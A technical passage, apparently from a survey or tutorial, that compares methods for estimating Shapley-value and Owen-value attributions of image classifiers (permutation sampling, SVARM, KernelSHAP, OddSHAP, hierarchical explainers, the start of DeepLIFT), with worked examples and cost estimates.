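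Pairing orderings removes all the error for one of the two artificial classifiers from the discussion of Hoeffding's inequality, and almost none for the other. When the score flips at every pixel, a coalition and its complement always have the same score, because 784 is an even number. The function is therefore entirely even, and one pair of orderings gives the correct value of zero for every pixel. When the score jumps only once, the even part is constant except when exactly half the pixels are visible, so pairing has almost nothing to remove, and ρ is only −1/783.

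Mitchell and colleagues compared antithetic sampling with four older methods on six tables with 8 to 107 columns. They used boosted decision trees, for which they could compute exact Shapley values. Antithetic sampling had the lowest error on all six tables. Reversing a list of features takes almost no time, so there is seldom a reason not to use antithetic sampling.

### Making every run count for every pixel

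A pixel's Shapley value is also the average of n smaller averages, one for each possible number of pixels already visible when it appears. With random orderings, how often each number comes up varies by chance. Stratified sampling fixes how many samples each number gets, which removes the variance between the n averages and leaves only the variation among coalitions of the same size. The classifier that jumps once gives all coalitions of the same size the same score, so one sample at each of the 784 sizes would give a pixel's value of 1/784 exactly.

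However, every pixel needs its own samples at every size. The version Mitchell and colleagues tested takes at least 2n² samples, and they had to leave it out for their tables with 90 and 107 columns. A digit would need 1.2 million samples, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels 5 billion.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, avoid this by no longer sampling marginal contributions. They rewrite the Shapley value as a difference between two weighted averages:

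$$\phi_i=\underbrace{\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,v(S\cup\{i\})}_{\text{average score with } i}-\underbrace{\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,v(S)}_{\text{average score without } i}$$

A pixel's Shapley value is the difference between two averages of the model's score, one over coalitions with the pixel and one over coalitions without it, both weighted as in the usual coalition formula. Each average can have its own sample, so the program never has to score the same coalition with and without the pixel. SVARM draws coalitions alternately from two distributions. A score from the first goes into the "with" average of every visible pixel, and a score from the second goes into the "without" average of every masked pixel. SVARM sets the probability of each coalition size so that every pixel receives coalitions in the right proportions, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

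Kolpaczki and colleagues proved a bound on the variance after T model runs, not counting a short warm-up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2H_n}{T}\left(\sigma_{i+}^2+\sigma_{i-}^2\right)$$

Here H is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the two variances are those of the scores with and without pixel i. Permutation sampling evaluates about T/n orderings in T model runs, so its variance is about nσ²/T. For a digit image with n = 784 pixels, SVARM replaces the factor n with about 14.5.

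The variances in the two formulas measure different things, so SVARM is not necessarily an improvement. SVARM averages whole scores, which can differ greatly from one coalition to the next, while permutation sampling averages the change caused by one pixel, which is usually tiny. For the classifier that jumps once, the scores with and without a given pixel each have a variance of about 0.25, so SVARM's bound is about 7/T. Permutation sampling has a variance of about 1/T, so it is the better choice here.

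A refinement called Stratified SVARM fixes this by keeping a separate average for each pixel and each coalition size. Every run now updates one average for every pixel, and coalitions of the same size tend to have similar scores. For the classifier that jumps once, the variance drops to zero. But the method must store about 2n² averages, which is a manageable 1.2 million for a digit but 5 billion for a photograph.

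Kolpaczki and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The players were 14 superpixels (irregular regions of similar pixels), few enough to calculate exact values. Stratified SVARM, in a version that never draws the same coalition twice, was about as accurate as the regression method KernelSHAP, and both were much more accurate than permutation sampling. Plain SVARM was usually less accurate than the stratified version. In a later benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues, SVARM had about half the mean squared error of permutation sampling on photographs divided into 16 patches. On the five problems with 30 to 101 players, SVARM had 5 to 32 times the error of permutation sampling. This would be expected if a single player's effect shrinks as the number of players grows while the scores vary as much as before.

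### Spreading the orderings evenly

Two independent random orderings are sometimes nearly the same, and scoring both then adds little information beyond scoring one. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods choose samples that cover the possibilities more evenly than random sampling does. They have long been used for numerical integration, where the samples are points in a cube, and Mitchell and colleagues adapted them to orderings.

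Kernel herding builds up the set of orderings one at a time. At each step, it draws 25 random candidates and keeps the one least similar to the orderings already chosen. Two orderings count as less similar when more pairs of players appear in opposite order. In theory, the error falls in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of orderings, so ten times as many orderings would cut the error to a tenth. A related method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, also chooses orderings one at a time but gives them unequal weights. Both methods compare each candidate with every earlier ordering, so they slow down as the set grows. Herding took four minutes to choose 1,000 orderings of 200 players.

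The second approach represents orderings as points on a sphere. Assigning each player a number and sorting the numbers gives an ordering. These lists of numbers can be represented as points on a sphere with n − 1 coordinates, where neighbouring points give similar orderings and opposite points give reversed ones. Spreading points over a sphere is much easier than spreading orderings directly. Orthogonal spherical codes use directions at right angles to one another, together with their opposites, which extends antithetic sampling from sets of 2 orderings to sets of up to 2(n − 1). Mitchell and colleagues proved that the resulting estimates are unbiased. Sobol permutations map a Sobol sequence, a standard list of evenly spread points in a cube, onto the sphere. The known error rates for Sobol points in a cube do not carry over to orderings.

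Mitchell and colleagues tested these methods on eight ImageNet photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and explained ResNet-50's top class for each. They grouped the pixels into tiles of 14 by 14, which gave 256 players, and blacked out the masked tiles. Each method used 100 orderings, or 25,700 model runs, which took about 40 seconds on one graphics processor. They repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds.

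| Method | Time to choose 100 orderings | Error on the eight photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent orderings | 0.001 s | generally higher than with the methods below |
| Orderings with their reverses | 0.001 s | close to the next three |
| Kernel herding | 3.05 s | no clear gain over reverses |
| Sequential Bayesian quadrature | 6.25 s | no clear gain over reverses |
| Orthogonal codes | 0.23 s | no clear gain over reverses |
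| Sobol permutations | 0.05 s | lowest on all eight |

The result for orthogonal codes is probably due to random directions already being nearly perpendicular. With 100 orderings, the method chooses 50 directions in a 255-dimensional space, where two random directions are typically within about 4 degrees of a right angle, so making them exactly perpendicular changes little.

The win for Sobol permutations is harder to judge, because nobody can calculate exact values for 256 players. Mitchell and colleagues instead measured each estimate's distance from the mean of the 25 repeats, which captures the scatter between repeats but would miss any error that all 25 share. On the six tables with boosted trees, where they had exact values, Sobol permutations did worse than antithetic sampling on four, while orthogonal codes beat antithetic sampling on all six once the samples were large enough. Sobol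 permutations still look like a sensible choice for a few hundred tiles, because they are quick to generate. They are hardly practical for single pixels, since the 25,700 runs in this test would get only halfway through one ordering of a photograph's 50,176 pixels.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017 as a way to get Shapley values from a regression. The idea is to approximate the value function by a linear one, in which each visible player adds a fixed amount to the score, and to read off those amounts as the attributions. The result depends on how much weight the regression gives to each coalition. Lundberg and Lee showed that the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values if the regression minimises

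$$\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\subsetneq N}\pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight π is the Shapley kernel. Its denominator is zero for the fully masked image and for the full image, so these two coalitions have infinite weight and the fit must match their scores exactly. The constant φ₀ must therefore equal v(∅), and the players' values must add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is the efficiency axiom. In practice, a program uses these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns, which avoids the infinite weights. Abraham Charnes and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result in 1988.

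In the min example, only two coalitions remain in the sum, each with one visible pixel, a score of 0 and a weight of 1/2. The regression therefore minimises (φ₁² + φ₂²)/2 subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 3, which gives φ₁ = φ₂ = 1.5, as before.

The full regression requires the scores of all 2ⁿ coalitions. KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to those. The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. For a digit, about 14% of the sampled images have just one pixel visible or just one pixel missing. Each run contributes to the estimates for all the players. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as it does for permutation sampling, and derived a formula for the standard error. They also pointed out that a sample can by chance leave the equations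 without a unique solution, so the estimator is not strictly unbiased.

Lundberg and Lee's evidence for KernelSHAP came from two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. They estimated the value of one feature in each tree 200 times at each sample size. With the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP's estimates were closer to the true value than those from sampling marginal contributions, while LIME's could converge to a different value. The comparison favoured KernelSHAP in two ways. First, the sampling method estimated each feature separately, so it did not reuse the scores along a walk, and it did not pair orderings. Second, KernelSHAP used a version of the lasso, a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, which suits a tree that ignores 97 of its features. The test showed that regression can save many runs, but it did not show that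 regression beats a well-designed permutation sampler, and it did not include images.

The regression is hard to solve at pixel level. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknowns. The standard method builds a matrix with one row and one column per unknown, or about 2.5 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. The computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of pixels. A large machine can manage this, but the number of model runs is a worse problem. Until the sample contains about 50,000 coalitions, many different heatmaps fit the scores perfectly. Permutation sampling produces one complete, unbiased but noisy heatmap from the same number of runs.

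A regression needs several observations per unknown for a stable fit. Fumagalli and colleagues use ten per unknown in their own regressions, and at that ratio a photograph needs 500,000 runs. A penalty such as the lasso produces an answer from fewer runs, but the heatmap then depends on the penalty as well as the classifier. KernelSHAP has also done poorly on MNIST, even though a digit has only 784 unknowns, which any computer can handle easily.

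### Pairing and repeats in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP can use pairing too, by scoring each sampled coalition together with its complement. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that, for large samples, this never increases the variance for a given number of pairs. They also proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two players, once the sample contains n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. This takes 2(n − 1) model runs, the same number of new runs as one ordering and its reverse.

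In tests on artificial functions with 4 players, sampling pairs of orderings and sampling pairs of coalitions (paired KernelSHAP) did about equally well. With 10 players, a pair of orderings gave much more accurate values than a pair of coalitions, but it took about 20 model runs instead of 2. KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of runs.

Permutation sampling has an advantage that this comparison does not measure. If the players fall into separate groups and the score is a sum with one term for each group, a single ordering gives every group exactly the right total, and only the division within each group is uncertain. Mayer and Wüthrich proved this and showed that KernelSHAP lacks the property. In an example with five players, two of them interacted only with each other, and one ordering and its reverse gave both their values exactly. After 100 samples, paired KernelSHAP still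 estimated −0.86 for a player whose value is −0.82. If a classifier responded to an object and its background separately, even one ordering would divide the credit correctly between them. Real networks rarely separate so cleanly, and Mayer and Wüthrich did not include any real networks in their examples.

Avoiding scoring the same coalition twice may also save model runs. Ordinary KernelSHAP draws coalitions with replacement, so it often repeats those with large weights. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, first fixes how many coalitions of each size to use and then draws that many different ones. The regression weights correct for each coalition's chance of selection. Once the sample includes every coalition, the values are exact, and Aanes's method of estimating standard errors takes this into account.

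Aanes tested the method on tabular life-expectancy data, with 5 features in one study and 16 in the other, and found it about as accurate as the *shapr* package, which already uses an improved weighting. There is less to gain with images. If a sampler draws 20,000 coalitions of a digit's pixels from the Shapley kernel, about 2,800 of the draws will be among the 1,568 coalitions with one pixel visible or one missing, so some of those must repeat. Repeats are rare among the other coalitions because there are so many of them.

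### Regression beyond straight lines

A linear function is a crude approximation to a neural network, and the part it misses becomes noise in the estimates. Several recent methods fit a more flexible function to the sampled scores and then calculate that function's Shapley values. RegressionMSR, for example, fits boosted decision trees, whose Shapley values can be computed quickly and exactly, and then corrects the result using the differences between the trees' predictions and the real scores.

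Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, builds on their result about odd and even parts. It works in three stages:

1. Score a sample of coalitions together with their complements.
2. Fit boosted trees to the scores and use them to find the strongest joint effects among odd numbers of players.
3. Fit a regression that contains only the single-player terms and those joint effects, and calculate its Shapley values.

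The even terms cannot affect the answer, so leaving them out makes room for more odd terms. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it reaches the exact values once it has scored every coalition. They also proved that the odd and even parts separate completely in a paired regression, which explains why paired KernelSHAP handles interactions between two players without including terms for them.

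The benchmark covers eight problems with 14 to 101 players and 30 predictions for each. In one problem, a vision transformer classifies ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 4 by 4 grid of patches. With only 16 players, all 65,536 coalitions can be scored to get exact values. The table shows the mean squared error on this problem and two of the others, at roughly 100 model runs per player. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples all coalition sizes equally often.

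| Method | Photographs, 16 patches (millionths) | Cancer data, 30 features (millionths) | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 120 | 110 | 2.7 |
| SVARM | 57 | 3,500 | 15 |
| LeverageSHAP | 35 | 32 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 10 | 300 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 4.2 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight problems. On the photographs it only matched RegressionMSR, but its error was about a ninth of permutation sampling's. Permutation sampling would need roughly nine times as many runs to reach the same error.

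A method's accuracy on tabular data does not reliably predict its accuracy on images. One competing method in the benchmark scores a fixed, carefully designed set of coalitions and assumes that players interact only in groups of four or fewer. It beat OddSHAP on most of the decision-tree problems. On the photographs, its error was four times that of permutation sampling, because interactions among five or more patches matter in a vision transformer. Single pixels presumably interact in even larger groups.

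OddSHAP also requires a lot of computation when there are many players. It uses one regression term for every ten model runs, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of runs. At 100 runs per player, treating each pixel of a photograph as a player would take 5 million runs and a regression with 500,000 terms. That is ten times as many terms as in KernelSHAP, so the regression matrix would be a hundred times as large.

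Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show what many of these estimators have in common. Let h be any approximation to the value function whose own Shapley values are easy to calculate. By the linearity axiom,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(h)+\phi_i(v-h)$$

The first term has no sampling error, so only the second has to be estimated. The closer h is to v, the less there is left to estimate. Some methods choose h explicitly, as RegressionMSR does with its trees, while KernelSHAP does so implicitly through its linear fit. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of estimators, the main part of the error depends only on h and on the probabilities used to sample coalitions. Their formula for the error becomes accurate once the number of runs exceeds the number of players, n, by a factor that grows with a power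 of log n. For a photograph's pixels, that means well over 50,000 runs.

EASE, the estimator proposed by Liu and colleagues, chooses h and how often to sample each coalition to minimize this error. It uses some of the runs for a pilot sample, from which it fits a first h and decides which coalitions to sample more often. It then draws a new sample for the final estimate. Liu and colleagues report lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of runs.

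### Choosing each coalition in the light of the last

*ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) adapts its sampling after every model run, whereas EASE adapts only once, after the pilot. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The prediction for a coalition relies most on scored coalitions that differ from it in few players. At each step, *ShapleIG* looks for the candidate coalition whose score should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, runs the classifier on it and updates the Gaussian process.

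Calculating the expected gain in information is usually the hard part of such a scheme. Rundel and colleagues proved that the gain has an exact formula here, because Shapley values are linear in the scores, and they found a way to evaluate it in time that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of players. Their estimator is consistent, and in tests on problems with 8 to 101 players, including explanations of vision models, it was more accurate than the leading alternatives when only a few runs were available.

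The method makes most sense when each score takes a lot of computation, for example when it requires retraining a model from scratch. Masking an image and classifying it again takes much less. In Mitchell and colleagues' test, a run of ResNet-50 took about 1.6 milliseconds. At that speed, scoring several more random coalitions is probably quicker than working out which one would be the most informative.

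## Grouping pixels into patches and regions

Most tools that compute Shapley values for photographs first group the pixels, so that each player is a patch or region whose pixels appear or disappear together. One reason is that a single pixel barely changes the score. *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023), a method for explaining object detectors, masks whole patches for this reason. The other reason is that fewer players require fewer model runs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, reaching a standard error of a tenth of the average share took about 78,000 orderings and 61 million model runs. The same calculation for n players gives about 100n orderings and 100n² runs, so halving the number of players cuts the runs to a quarter.

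| Players in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | Orderings | Model runs | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,176 single pixels | 5 million | 250 billion | 8 years |
| 784 patches of 8 by 8 | 78,000 | 61 million | 17 hours |
| 196 patches of 16 by 16 | 19,500 | 3.8 million | 1 hour |
| 49 patches of 32 by 32 | 4,800 | 230,000 | 4 minutes |

As with the digit, these figures are based on the assumptions that the score rises by 1 in total and that the variances of all the players add up to about 1.

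### Patches and superpixels

The simplest grouping is a fixed grid, like the 14 by 14 tiles that Mitchell and colleagues used. The grid does not depend on the content of the image, so a single patch can contain part of a dog's ear and part of the sky behind it.

Superpixels, the irregular regions that Kolpaczki and colleagues used as players, follow the image's content more closely. The usual algorithm for finding them is SLIC, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as k-means clustering in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. SLIC starts with cluster centres spaced evenly over the image. It then assigns each pixel to the centre it resembles most, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps. This turns tens of thousands of pixels into a few hundred compact regions whose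 borders tend to follow the edges of objects. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) also lists object proposals and semantic masks as possible players.

A tool usually draws a pixel heatmap from such players by dividing each region's value equally among its pixels, as Kuroki and Yamasaki do with their patches. Suppose an image has four pixels, and the classifier's score is 12 if pixels 1, 2 and 3 are all visible and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 0. If we group pixels 1 and 2 into one patch and pixels 3 and 4 into another, the score is 12 only when both patches are visible, so each patch gets 6 and each pixel gets 3.

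Pixel 4 now gets as much credit as the others, although it never affects the score. If one half of a patch raises the score and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the whole patch can look irrelevant. The patch totals also differ from the sums of the pixels' Shapley values, which are 8 and 4, because grouping pixels changes the players in the game. Reporting only the patch totals would not remove this difference.

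Sampling can take many hours even with only a few hundred regions. In *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) used SLIC to divide a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions. They drew 50,000 random orderings to explain EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. On a supercomputer with Nvidia A100 processors, 1,000 orderings took roughly an hour, so all 50,000 would take about 50 hours.

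Czarnecki and colleagues spent most of those 50 hours estimating the joint effects of every pair of regions. They did this because they wanted to pick ten important regions that were not all alike, and seven of the ten highest-valued regions lay on the bear's shoulders. Estimating the joint effects takes up to about 30,000 model runs per ordering, whereas estimating only the Shapley values of the 247 regions takes 246 new runs. At 1,000 orderings an hour, the larger calculation comes to about 8,000 runs a second, which is plausible for a small network on that hardware. At the same speed, estimating only the Shapley values from 50,000 orderings would take about 25 minutes.

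### Owen values

In a fixed set of regions, each region has to be small enough to show detail but large enough to keep the computation manageable. Hierarchical methods avoid choosing one size in advance. They arrange the pixels in a tree, with the whole image at the top and smaller regions at each level below, and calculate Owen values instead of Shapley values.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this variant of the Shapley value in 1977 for players who belong to groups. It averages a player's marginal contributions only over orderings in which the members of each group appear consecutively. In a tree of nested groups, this condition applies at every level. If every region splits in two until only single pixels remain, 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n! orderings qualify, or 8 of 24 for four pixels.

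Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a recursive formula for such a binary tree:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2\\[6pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if } T \text{ does not split}\end{cases}$$

Here T is a region that contains pixel i, Q is the set of visible pixels outside T, and T₁ is the half of T that contains i. The calculation starts with T as the whole image and Q empty. At each split, the other half T₂ is either fully masked or fully visible, and the two cases have equal weight. When T cannot be split further, the calculation divides T's marginal contribution equally among its pixels.

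In the four-pixel example, let the tree split the image into the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and each pair into single pixels. For pixel 3, the other pair is masked or visible, and so is pixel 4, which gives four marginal contributions:

| Already visible | Change in score when pixel 3 appears |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| pixel 4 | 0 |
| pixels 1 and 2 | 12 |
| pixels 1, 2 and 4 | 12 |

The average is 6. Pixel 1 raises the score only when pixels 2, 3 and 4 are already visible, which is one of its four cases, so it gets 3. Pixel 2 also gets 3, and pixel 4 gets 0.

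Calculating all four Owen values requires the classifier's scores for 12 of the 16 coalitions. The other four, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, aren't needed because each splits both pairs. The Shapley value does use them. For example, it includes the increase from 0 to 12 when pixel 2 is added to {1, 3}, which the Owen value omits.

The result also depends on how the tree pairs the pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
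|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patch values shared equally, pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Owen value, pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Owen value, pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

### Splitting regions on a budget

Evaluating a whole tree is unnecessary if most of the image hardly matters. The best-known implementation is the Partition explainer in SHAP, the software package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. It concentrates a limited number of model runs on the regions that seem most important, and ShapBPT works in essentially the same way:

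1. Score the fully masked image and the full image. The difference is the value of the whole image as a single region.
2. Choose a region T with a set Q of visible pixels around it, cut it into T₁ and T₂, and run the classifier on Q ∪ T₁ and Q ∪ T₂.
3. Add four entries to the list of candidates: each half with the other half masked, and each half with the other half visible. Each entry has half the weight of the one it came from.
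4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then share the value left on each region among its pixels.

Each split takes only two runs because the scores of Q and Q ∪ T are known from earlier steps. The values add up to the total required by the efficiency axiom because a split only divides a region's value between its halves.

In their main text, Rashid and colleagues next split the region with the largest total value. Their pseudocode instead orders the list by weight alone, which would work through the tree level by level because the weights halve at every level. SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source code of the Partition explainer, multiplies the weight by the absolute change in the score, so a region that strongly lowers the score also gets an early split. But a region whose halves have large, opposite effects can barely change the score as a whole, and may stay unsplit until the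 budget runs out.

Because every split adds four entries, the number of splits quadruples from one level to the next. Expanding a whole binary tree to depth d takes 2 runs for the first level, 10 for the first two and 42 for the first three, or

$$2\,(1+4+\dots+4^{d-1})=\tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^d-1)$$

in general. Rashid and colleagues print d − 1 in the exponent of their closed form, but their own recurrence gives d. A balanced tree needs about log₂ n levels to reach single pixels, and 4 to that power is n². This agrees with SHAP's *Exact explainer*, a page of the package's documentation, which puts the cost of exact Owen values at the order of n². For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n² still means nearly 2 billion runs, or about three weeks at a thousand runs a second.

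The Partition explainer's default budget is 500 runs. That is enough to expand four levels completely, down to 16 blocks of 56 by 56 pixels, with about 330 runs left for finer detail. Alternatively, the search could follow a single path to one 14 by 14 tile, which takes eight cuts. After each cut, the surrounding regions can be masked or visible in more combinations, and covering all of them takes 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 runs. Each further cut roughly doubles this total, so a tree that isolates an object in fewer cuts saves many runs.

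The search involves almost no randomness, so repeated runs give essentially the same heatmap and can't be used to judge its accuracy, unlike batches of random orderings in permutation sampling. Checking whether the budget was large enough requires increasing it and seeing how much the heatmap changes.

### Trees of rectangles

SHAP's image tools build the tree from axis-aligned splits. Each step halves a rectangle along its longer side regardless of the image's content, so the first cut may go through the object that the classifier recognised.

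*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduces h-Shap, a method that cuts a square into four quadrants and calculates the exact Shapley values of those four players, using 16 model runs. It then cuts up only the quadrants whose values exceed a threshold, and stops at a minimum size. Two rounds of halving in the Partition explainer produce the same rectangles as one round of h-Shap.

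h-Shap differs from the Owen value mainly in that it masks everything outside the quadrant it is examining, while the Owen value also requires scores with the neighbouring regions visible. Following one path to a 14 by 14 tile therefore takes h-Shap 64 runs instead of 510. In general, h-Shap needs at most 16k log₄ n runs to find k important pixels among n.

Teneggi and colleagues proved that the result equals the exact Shapley values under the assumption that the score is 1 if at least one important pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. In any ordering, the first important pixel to appear gets all the credit, so each of the k important pixels has a Shapley value of 1/k. h-Shap assigns these equal shares directly to the pixels it has found. The assumption is reasonable for their example, where a blood smear counts as infected if it contains at least one infected cell. However, the smallest squares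 must be about the size of a cell. With squares of 5 by 5 pixels, the network could no longer recognise a cell from one square, and the heatmap broke down.

The same problem arises when a quadrant border cuts through an object. If the classifier needs both halves of the object, both quadrants get a positive value in the first round. In the next round, h-Shap examines each quadrant with the other one masked, so the score stays at 0 and the search finds nothing. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results, or using a tree that follows the content of the image.

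### Trees built from the image

ShapBPT uses such a tree, a binary partition tree originally developed for image coding. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

until only the whole image is left. All three quantities refer to the merged region, and the first term adds up the squared ranges of the colour channels. Doubling the colour range makes a merge four times as costly, while doubling the area only makes it twice as costly. Regions of similar colour therefore merge early, and the area term keeps the tree reasonably balanced. The perimeter term favours compact shapes. In a test on 100 photographs, leaving out colour reduced the best overlap with annotated objects by 24%, and leaving out the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

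Building this tree requires no model runs. The search then starts at the top of the tree and uses the classifier's scores to choose which regions to split. It can split them only along the tree's colour-based boundaries.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* also uses the classifier to build the tree. An edge detector first divides the image into closed segments. The method then runs the classifier on each segment with the rest of the image masked, and merges neighbouring segments with similar scores. The resulting tree usually has four or five levels. A region can have more than two parts, so for each part the Owen formula has to consider every combination of the others. For 50 pixels in two groups of five subgroups of five, this requires 9,724 coalitions, compared with about 10¹⁵ for exact Shapley values.

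This construction is meant to keep the levels consistent, so that if the classifier recognises a dog in a small segment, it also recognises one in the larger region containing it. *O-Shap* presents a proof that its merging rule guarantees this, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores. A neural network doesn't have to satisfy that assumption. In the four-pixel example, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} each score 0 alone but score 12 together.

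The method took about 2.5 seconds to explain a 224 by 224 photograph, whether the network was ResNet-18 or the much deeper ResNet-101. h-Shap took less than half a second on either network. *O-Shap* describes the running time of ordinary SHAP as exponential in the number of pixels, but the SHAP times it reports rise only from 1.6 to 4.2 seconds as the image grows from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256, so the version it tested must have been an approximation too.

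### Is the Owen value the right quantity?

A pixel's Owen value generally differs from its Shapley value. In the four-pixel example, pixel 3 has an Owen value of 6 and a Shapley value of 4. More model runs bring the estimates closer to the Owen values for the chosen tree, which may be far from the Shapley values. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a page of examples, notes that the package's exact, permutation and partition methods all give the same answer with unlimited runs if they respect the same tree, so their agreement is not evidence that they have found the Shapley values.

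According to SHAP's documentation, the two quantities coincide for linear models. They also coincide when no joint effect in the score involves more than two pixels, because the tree eventually separates the two pixels and gives each half of their joint effect, as the Shapley value does. For effects that involve more pixels, the credit depends on where the tree cuts the group. If an effect needs 100 pixels and the first cut to divide them separates one pixel from the other 99, that pixel gets half the credit, while its Shapley share would be a hundredth. Deep networks probably have many joint effects of this size, so the difference can be large.

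There are still good reasons to prefer the Owen value. According to SHAP's documentation, it gives a group of correlated features the credit the group would have received as a single player. In the four-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 have Owen values of 3 each, which add up to the 6 that their patch received. Someone can therefore start with a coarse heatmap and refine one region later without changing any region's total. With Shapley values, the two pixels add up to 8, and a region's total depends on how the rest of the image is divided.

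The masked images should also be closer to the classifier's training data, because the coalitions in an Owen calculation consist mostly of whole regions, while random orderings of single pixels produce scattered dots. They can still be too unlike the training data, since ResNet-50 classified photographs with whole patches blacked out as mazes and crossword puzzles.

*O-Shap* argues on more theoretical grounds that the symmetry and null player axioms don't suit images. A convolutional network may respond to a group of neighbouring pixels even when any one of them is removed, and *O-Shap* claims that the null player axiom would wrongly give them all zero. However, the axiom applies only to a pixel that makes no difference to any coalition. A pixel that is redundant only while its neighbours are visible gets credit from the coalitions in which they are masked. If every pixel in the group made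 no difference to any coalition, revealing them one by one would never change the score, so the group would have no effect either.

*O-Shap* replaces the two axioms with group versions, in which symmetry applies only within a group and only a group with no effect must receive zero. It states that the Owen value is then the only solution, but sharing each patch's Shapley value equally among its pixels also satisfies these conditions and gives different values in the four-pixel example. The uniqueness result that Teneggi and colleagues cite has stricter conditions, including symmetry between groups as well as within them. The practical arguments about stable totals and more natural masks seem much stronger than the axiomatic one.

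Using Owen values also requires choosing a tree, and this choice affects the heatmap. Rashid and colleagues report that ShapBPT matched annotated objects better than rectangles did and that participants in a small user study preferred it. But when the budget runs out, ShapBPT colours each remaining region evenly, and the borders of these regions come from the photograph. The heatmap can therefore trace a dog's outline even if the classifier responded only to its nose. Repeating the calculation with a different tree and a larger budget helps to distinguish outlines produced by the classifier from those produced by the tree.

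## How DeepLIFT scores pixels against a reference image

All the methods so far run the classifier on many partly masked images, about 50,000 for a single random ordering of a photograph's pixels. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the image and once on a reference image, then scores every pixel in one backward pass through the layers. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) designed the first version, described in *Not Just A Black Box*, to fix a weakness of gradients. Later work linked DeepLIFT to Shapley values, but the link is only approximate.

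### Where gradients mislead

A typical unit in an image network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU. The ReLU keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Gradients are quick to compute for all pixels at once, and many methods score a pixel by multiplying its gradient by its value.

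Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the first problem, saturation, with a small network that computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2). The output rises with i1 + i2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, although the inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. Masking one input at a time also gives each input a score of zero, as it did for "1 OR 1".

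The second problem is that gradient times input jumps at thresholds. For a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), both the output and gradient times input are 0 at x = 10. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias.

### Differences, multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT replaces the tiny change with the whole change from a reference image. The user chooses only that image. Running the network on it gives every unit t in every layer a reference activation t⁰, and running the network on the real image gives the actual activation. The difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the inputs of the unit so that their contributions C satisfy

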